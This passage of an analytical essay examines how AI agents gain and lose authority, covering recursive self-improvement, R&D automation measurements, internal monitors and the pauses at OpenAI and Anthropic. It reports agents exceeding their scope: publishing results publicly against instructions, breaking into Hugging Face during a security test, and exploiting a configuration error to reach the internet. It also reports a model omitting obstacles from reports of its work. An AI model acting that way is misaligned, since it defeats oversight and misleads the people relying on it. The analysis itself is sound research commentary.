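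McKinsey's flat profit figures don't show that delegation brings no advantage, and so no pressure to delegate, because we would also expect flat profits if agents were useful to every company at once. In the example above, both companies drop their checks and both earn less, because each gains customers only while the other keeps its checks. Competition may also lead companies to pass the savings on to customers through lower prices.

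OpenAI reports that US public companies using its business products had more assets, more employees and higher spending on research and development than those that didn't. But large, rich companies can more easily afford to experiment, so they may have been ahead before they adopted AI. McKinsey's smaller organisations are a better, if rough, test of whether competition pushes companies to deploy agents. Large organisations moved well ahead in scaling agents in a year, and the smaller ones didn't follow. Perhaps the smaller ones compete mainly with one another, or the pressure takes longer than a year to reach them. About a fifth of McKinsey's respondents also said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and a company that can't afford more agents can't respond to a rival by deploying them.

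To test the argument, researchers would need to follow companies that sell similar products but require different amounts of human approval. If the argument is right, companies that keep requiring approval should lose customers or drop the requirement soon after a rival does, and this should happen faster where customers can easily switch. Companies that restored human approval after a failure would be especially useful to follow, because competition should make it hard for them to keep it.

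## When agents help to build better agents

Most of the loops described so far stop once the agents' authority catches up with their reliability. AI companies can raise that limit because they build the agents. If a company's agents help it build a better model, that model can do more of the work on the next one. Autonomy could then compound in the strict sense, with each gain proportional to the level already reached.

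People at an AI company hand research work to agents, which speeds up the research. Faster research produces better models and tools, and people then hand those models more of the work. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, but some writers apply that name to any technology that contributes to its own progress, and others only to one that improves itself without human help. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) prefer "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that better AI keeps speeding up AI progress even if outside inputs, such as the number of researchers and the supply of computing power, stop growing.

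Progress can accelerate before agents do all the research. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report partly for overlooking the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation. Even full automation would not guarantee a lasting acceleration, because each new idea might be much harder to find than the last.

### What each round has to return

If each round of the loop improves the agents by the same percentage as the round before, growth is exponential. If the percentage rises from round to round, growth is faster than exponential. If it falls, the gains fade unless something outside the loop adds to them.

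Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for acceleration as a product:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when a company can train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them weakens the whole loop.

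They estimate the first term at 1, since efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Doubling the effort therefore eventually doubles efficiency. For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so the loop sustains itself if that gain is enough to double research effort. This requires effort to grow at a continuous rate of about 15 per cent per point.

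Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual rate is about 9 per cent per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points gives the 9 per cent rate. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

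A loop of that strength still amplifies an initial gain. Suppose extra staff and computing power double algorithmic efficiency. The better models then raise research effort by 48 per cent, which eventually raises efficiency by another 48 per cent. The next two rounds add 25 and 13 per cent, and later rounds add progressively less. Efficiency levels off at nearly five times its starting level, compared with twice that level without the loop.

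The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average, because it uses the engineers' fourfold estimate without adjustment and because staff time is only one input to research. But the recent rate could be higher than the average. If the engineers' productivity grew by 40 per cent over the first eight points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last eight, the recent rate would be 13 per cent.

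The 15 per cent threshold is at least as uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing, and Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that differ widely. With their other values unchanged, the threshold would be:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they use) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
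| 10-fold | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a loop returning 9 per cent per point would already be strong enough. If research effort has been growing faster than they assume, the threshold would be higher. They suspect it has, because OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally rose 100-fold in six months. Their conclusion is therefore a reasonable reading of poor data, but changing one input could reverse it.

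### How much research agents lead

Handing over work is the easiest link to observe. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses the research organisation Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it "leads", able to complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision.

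Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. An AL5 system would identify a problem, decide how to address it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without a person.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The index could also make a small change in each task look like a large one overall. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved a large group of them to AL4 at once.

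"A person supervises" may also suggest more human checking than takes place. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. According to Mint, an automatic monitor examines every action before it happens, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. The researchers who assigned the tasks presumably look at the results, but nobody could follow the steps of 30,000 agents.

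OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

Those agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Because that figure leaves out failures, the share of all such tasks that agents completed alone must be lower than the share of successes they completed alone. If, for example, agents succeeded at 60 per cent of the tasks and needed help with 55 per cent of those successes, they completed 27 per cent of all the tasks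 alone.

People at OpenAI also kept most of the decisions about direction. They set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produce. This alone is weak evidence that people do the planning, since a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out. But it fits the records from Claude Code, where users made most of the planning decisions and the agent made most of the execution decisions.

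### Reading a share that can't pass 100 per cent

Companies often describe delegation by the share of their code that AI writes. Google has put the share of its new code at 25 per cent, later at 50 and then at 75. Each increase tripled the odds, which are the ratio of AI's share to people's share, although the equal steps make the growth look linear. For every 100 lines that people wrote, AI wrote 33, then 100, then 300.

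| Share written by AI | Odds | AI lines per 100 human lines |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/3 | 33 |
| 50% | 1 | 100 |
| 75% | 3 | 300 |
| 90% (if the odds triple again) | 9 | 900 |
| 96% (if they triple once more) | 27 | 2,700 |

The odds can keep tripling for as long as AI writes ever more code for each line a person writes, but the share has to level off. Neither number alone shows how much code AI writes in total, because the odds would also triple if AI's output stayed the same and people wrote a third as much.

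In Anthropic's index, the share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, which is at least a 34-fold increase in the odds. If the odds grew by the same factor over the next six months, Claude would lead about 92 per cent of the work by February 2027. Two readings are too few to tell whether this growth will continue, and the tasks that agents don't yet lead may be the hardest to hand over.

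### Who approves the code

If an engineer must approve a change before the company merges it into its shared software, an agent has no authority over that change, even if it wrote every line. By the middle of 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the constraint as Claude wrote more.

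The company compared this to Amdahl's law, which describes how the part of a job that doesn't get faster limits how much faster the whole job can get. If a change used to take six hours to write and two to review, an agent that wrote it instantly would make the whole job only four times as fast. If the agent's larger output took three hours to review, the job would be less than three times as fast.

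Code volume is therefore a poor measure of both research progress and authority. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but this does not mean that Anthropic's models improved eight times as fast. The constraint also gives the company a reason to hand the review to agents, which would give them more authority over the code. Whether it does so depends on how much it trusts the reviewing model, and line counts don't measure that trust.

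Deciding what to try is closer to having authority than writing code is, and some evidence suggests that agents are getting better at it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared human researchers' decisions with Claude's. The Claude models that Anthropic released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. Someone still has to accept the agent's suggestions, but a researcher who finds that the agent is usually right has less reason to overrule it.

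### Is research going faster?

The best evidence on the rest of the loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

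Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, and found that AI had mostly assisted researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions.

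This is faster than Anthropic had reported. In September the company found no sustained twofold acceleration. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document published with the model) put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7-fold. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration.

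Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying publishing it could help other developers speed up. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it's hard to tell by how much.

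The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate progress in general. METR also noted that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Staff estimates of productivity are no substitute for the index. They came from informal Slack polls, and METR considered them very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, about double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, that doubling would meet the 15 per cent condition if the two models were less than 4.5 ECI points apart.

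### A faster pace and a self-sustaining one

Even if Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, the loop may still be below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, each improvement in capabilities leads to a further improvement about 56 per cent as large. If outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate, a loop of that strength eventually makes capabilities grow 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as they would without it, and the pace then stays constant. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes this outcome. To show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, researchers would have to see the pace keep rising without growth in computing power or staff, but Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

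Naam reads the companies' data more sceptically. He thinks agents' performance on OpenAI's real research tasks has been roughly flat, despite rapid gains on benchmarks. If he's right, the loop is weak where it matters most, because the next improvement would have to come from those tasks. OpenAI, however, says that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. Even a flat rate could hide progress if researchers gave agents harder problems as the agents improved.

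Those who expect the loop to strengthen point to the unreleased models. According to thezvi, the public models alone still allow the argument that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate, but the unreleased models make that argument hard to sustain. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra, of METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. The unreleased models' results do weaken the case for a single jump, but they come from only a few models trained between July and October, and the early part of a curve that levels off would look much the same.

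METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the assessment. Cunningham and colleagues describe how a bottleneck could turn an acceleration into a temporary spurt. Suppose training a model takes 50 units of computing power for one process and 50 for another, and agents can improve only the first. If they halve the first process's computing power three times, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, then about 56. The total can never fall below the 50 units the second process needs, so efficiency can at most double, however much the agents improve the first.

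Experiments may be such a bottleneck. In 2024, about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work outside final training runs, and agents that came up with ten times as many ideas couldn't test them all without more chips. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company's records began in January 2025, but its computing power had also grown, so it's unclear how much agents contributed.

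Money could relieve some of this pressure. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power to train better models. Cunningham and colleagues leave this wider loop out of their 15 per cent calculation and expect it to work more slowly. Including it would lower the threshold for research effort, so acceleration might become self-sustaining even if agents fell short of 15 per cent per point.

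A company could reduce the uncertainty about the middle of the loop by randomly assigning older and newer models to comparable research teams with the same computing power. It could then measure how much more progress the teams with the newer model made for each additional ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues call for such a trial. Its results would replace the weakest number in their calculation, the engineers' own estimate of their productivity.

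### From better models to more authority

The economic model has no term for permission, but Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI could automate from research it has automated, because companies may keep employing people they no longer need, or regulation may require them to. If a company's staff insist on approving every experiment, better agents will spend more time waiting for approval, and research effort will respond less to capability. The authority given to agents can therefore limit the loop as well as result from it. The people who run the companies can also stop the loop, as they did when they paused training in 2026.

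Outside the companies, faster progress would make it sensible to drop checks sooner. In the earlier payments example, where a mistake costs $10,000, the employee's check would stop being worthwhile after about eight and a half months instead of 17 if time horizons doubled twice as fast. Faster progress on well-defined tasks may not carry over to handling payments, though, and the company would still have to notice the improvement and decide to change its rule.

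## When authority is withheld or withdrawn

AI companies took authority back from their own agents several times in 2026. These withdrawals test the claim that authority ratchets, meaning it can widen but seldom narrows. If the claim is right, even slow growth adds up, because almost nothing offsets it.

### What would count against a ratchet

A withdrawal of authority counts against the ratchet claim if it lasts. Suppose a company cuts its agents off from the internet after an accident. If they still have no access a year after engineers fixed the cause, their authority has narrowed, but getting it back within two weeks would make the loss only temporary. A company can also replace one permission with an equally broad one, for example by ending blanket approval of shell commands and letting a second model approve them. That would support the ratchet claim, because the agent can still do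 as much without asking a person.

Some changes tighten one permission and loosen another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* defines one grant as narrower than another if it is stricter in at least one respect and looser in none. Under this rule, an agent that may only edit files has less authority than one that may also browse the web. But a company that replaces an agent's permission to browse with permission to release software has neither narrowed nor widened the agent's authority.

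A pause that ends with everything restored delays growth but does not change its rate. If authority doubles every five months, an 11-day pause leaves it about 5 per cent lower at every later date than it would have been.

### Three pauses at OpenAI

The first pause involved a model that OpenAI designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model took unwanted actions while a limited group of staff were using it. In one case it published a result on a public website, although its user had told it to post only to an internal channel. OpenAI withdrew access for a period it doesn't specify. By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks.

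OpenAI brought the model back with a new monitor that follows the whole run and can stop it and alert the user, who decides whether it continues. Many earlier controls judged one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI made the first version of the monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. It says this didn't weaken the safeguards, but it gives no figures for interruptions or missed actions before and after the adjustment.

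The second pause followed an incident in July, when agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the pause. The company first halted research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools to reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed the jobs one by one. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

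Several restrictions outlasted this pause. OpenAI now isolates research jobs more strictly, gives them fewer standing privileges and monitors more of them. When the monitor raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The default is therefore to pause, whereas an agent on auto-approve continues unless someone objects. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models, which gives the company a financial reason to scale it back later.

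In the third pause, in September, OpenAI stopped the training and internal use of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The models had no internet access when training and use resumed. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still described training without live internet access as the responsible approach.

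The internet ban is the best evidence here against a strict ratchet, because it stayed in place after the pause and became company policy. However, it applies to training. OpenAI gives models broader access when staff start using them for practical work, and again when it releases them, with a safety review before each stage. The company also bases the ban on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so it could lift it if those improve.

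News reports made the September pause look four weeks long, but it was shorter. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the pause on 26 September, within a day of the announcement. OpenAI announced only on 23 October that training had resumed, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

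Outsiders also have to trust OpenAI about some of the repairs. The day before that announcement, METR and another safety evaluator, Redwood Research, disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

### A release held back and a training run delayed

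In late September OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what work it had done (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November.

The replacement may not have solved both problems. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Because that comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra may still report its work better than the model OpenAI held back.

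Holding back a release takes nothing away from existing customers, but OpenAI added a check that affects them when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September. A monitor can pause a task that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues, while in OpenAI's API the task stops. OpenAI also limited the model's most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. It expected to reduce unnecessary interruptions and widen access for people who defend computer systems.

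Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if the safeguards in its own report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But in November it disclosed that it had temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

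On 30 November Anthropic went further and delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Pre-training is the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had prompted the delay, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security progress by January.

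Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period that affects the loop in which agents help to build better agents. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research into making later models more capable. The wait takes up 16 per cent of the time between such models if one arrives every 90 days, and 47 per cent if one arrives every 30 days. A fixed wait therefore slows the loop more as the loop speeds up, and at most 26 models a year could each help to build the next. The effect is weaker in practice because older models can continue the research during the wait.

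Competition gives companies a reason to keep such restrictions short. OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, and its leaders called for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to rivals. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers agree on a capability limit and stay below it until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that no such agreement is in force.

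### How many clean runs should earn a wider grant

AI companies decided on these pauses case by case. An organisation can instead set rules in advance for when an agent gains or loses authority. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends widening authority within one class of action at a time. Under this approach, evidence from one class doesn't count towards another, and a minimum level of human approval remains permanently. An agent with a good record of restarting test servers would still have to ask before restarting a live one.

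Such a rule needs a threshold. Suppose a company will let an agent act alone once it is 95 per cent confident that the agent fails on less than 1 per cent of runs. An agent that fails on exactly 1 per cent of runs completes n runs without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5 per cent at 299 runs, so the company needs 299 runs without a failure. At the same confidence level, n runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n.

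This standard is stricter than the one used by the manager who raised an agent's limit as its record grew. Her estimate of the failure rate fell to 1 per cent after 98 clean runs, but it was an average over the possible rates, not an upper limit. Those 98 runs rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent.

| Claim about the failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
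|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A threshold of 95 per cent success for every class of action is safe only if mistakes are cheap. In the payments example, where a check costs $50, a company should keep checking an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time if a mistake costs more than $1,000. The company would have to measure what its mistakes cost before it could set a sensible threshold.

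Requiring a perfect record also holds back many good agents. An agent that fails once in 200 runs on average fails half as often as the 1 per cent claim allows, but it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. But a company that restarts the count after every failure will eventually promote a bad agent. An agent that fails exactly 1 per cent of the time takes about 1,900 runs on average to produce 299 clean ones in a row. The company should fix the number of runs beforehand and count every failure. As in the manager's case, the result also depends on reviewers noticing the failures.

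The rule slows the growth of an agent's authority most for rare actions. An agent that edits 100 files a day could collect 299 clean edits in three days, while one that changes a supplier's bank details once a week would need almost six years to collect as many clean changes. Mistakes in rare actions are often expensive, so a strict rule would leave many of the riskiest decisions with people. It would also stop agents from earning authority over harder work by succeeding at easy work, which is one way autonomy could compound. A company could collect evidence faster by testing the agent on simulated changes, but it would have to show that success in the simulation predicts success with real suppliers.

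To make authority reversible, the company also needs a rule for demotion. In the manager's model, a single failure could halve the agent's limit. A company wanting to avoid overreacting might withdraw authority after seven failures in 300 runs. In any given 300 runs, that rule would have about a 3 per cent chance of demoting an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time, and about an 80 per cent chance of demoting one that fails 3 per cent of the time. The demotion also has to take effect. Jarmak points out that a review can record a rejection and still leave the agent able to carry out the action.

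### Authority that lapses with its evidence

An agent's record can stop being relevant even if the agent hasn't changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* describes a trading agent whose owner tested it in calm markets and then let it trade alone. If the market becomes turbulent, the tests no longer show that the agent is safe. Under the proposed system, its authority would shrink automatically, perhaps to smaller trades, trades that a person approves, or recommendations only. The agent could regain authority when the evidence applied again, but never beyond a limit set by its owner.

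The system also covers actions that are already waiting. It assigns a new state number each time the agent's authority changes. If the agent gets permission for a trade under state 41 and its limit shrinks before the trade goes through, the state becomes 42. The final checkpoint then rejects the old permission, and the agent has to apply again. Similarly, an agent that rewrites its own instructions or learns a new skill doesn't automatically keep its earlier authority.

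This would remove one cause of ratchets, the standing permission that nobody deletes. But someone has to list in advance what each piece of evidence depends on, and a change in something left off the list may leave the agent's authority intact. So far, only controlled tests in simulated trading support the proposal. The owner can also raise the ceiling, so the system makes authority reversible but doesn't guarantee that it stays limited.

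Expiry dates are a simpler version of the same idea. Suppose a team grants its agent four new permissions a month. If none expires, the agent has 48 after a year and 96 after two. If each expires after three months and the team renews half, the total levels off at 24. If the team renews every permission without review, the total grows as it would without expiry dates.

### Withdrawals that make the news and those that don't

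Some users want to withdraw authority even when an agent does its job well. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. The students trusted it least when it sent an email to a professor, rating their trust at 3.10 out of 5 and their wish for it to ask first at 4.65. Some regretted delegating even when they rated the result a success, because the agent had acted without first showing them what it would do.

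Checking coursework before submission had higher stakes but didn't produce the same reaction. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people react most strongly to actions that are irreversible and visible to others. But the study had only one task of that kind. Also, the agent in the coursework task only identified the right file, so the students could check its choice before handing anything in. Each session lasted about 45 minutes, too short to show whether the students would still want to approve emails after months without a bad one.

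Amazon, which uses agents in its own operations, tightened its review rules after the outages described earlier. One company's decision doesn't show how often others restore human approval after a failure, or how long they keep it.

The reported cases are also a selected sample. Suppose companies widen their agents' authority 1,000 times in a year and narrow it 50 times. If journalists report one in 500 of the widenings and half of the narrowings, readers will see two widenings and 25 narrowings, and will wrongly conclude that narrowing is more common.

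Some increases in agents' authority go almost unnoticed. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August, the same month OpenAI announced its two-week training pause. The pause affected OpenAI's research, while the new default could change how often thousands of developers' agents asked for approval. Most respondents to Illumio's survey had also stopped requiring some approvals within a year, despite widespread reluctance to leave serious decisions unchecked.

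Small withdrawals, such as a developer deleting a permission rule after a problem, go unreported too. A company that saves old versions of Claude Code's settings file could track them by counting how many rules its developers add and delete each month, and how many deleted rules they restore within 90 days. If authority ratchets, developers will delete few rules or soon restore most of those they delete.
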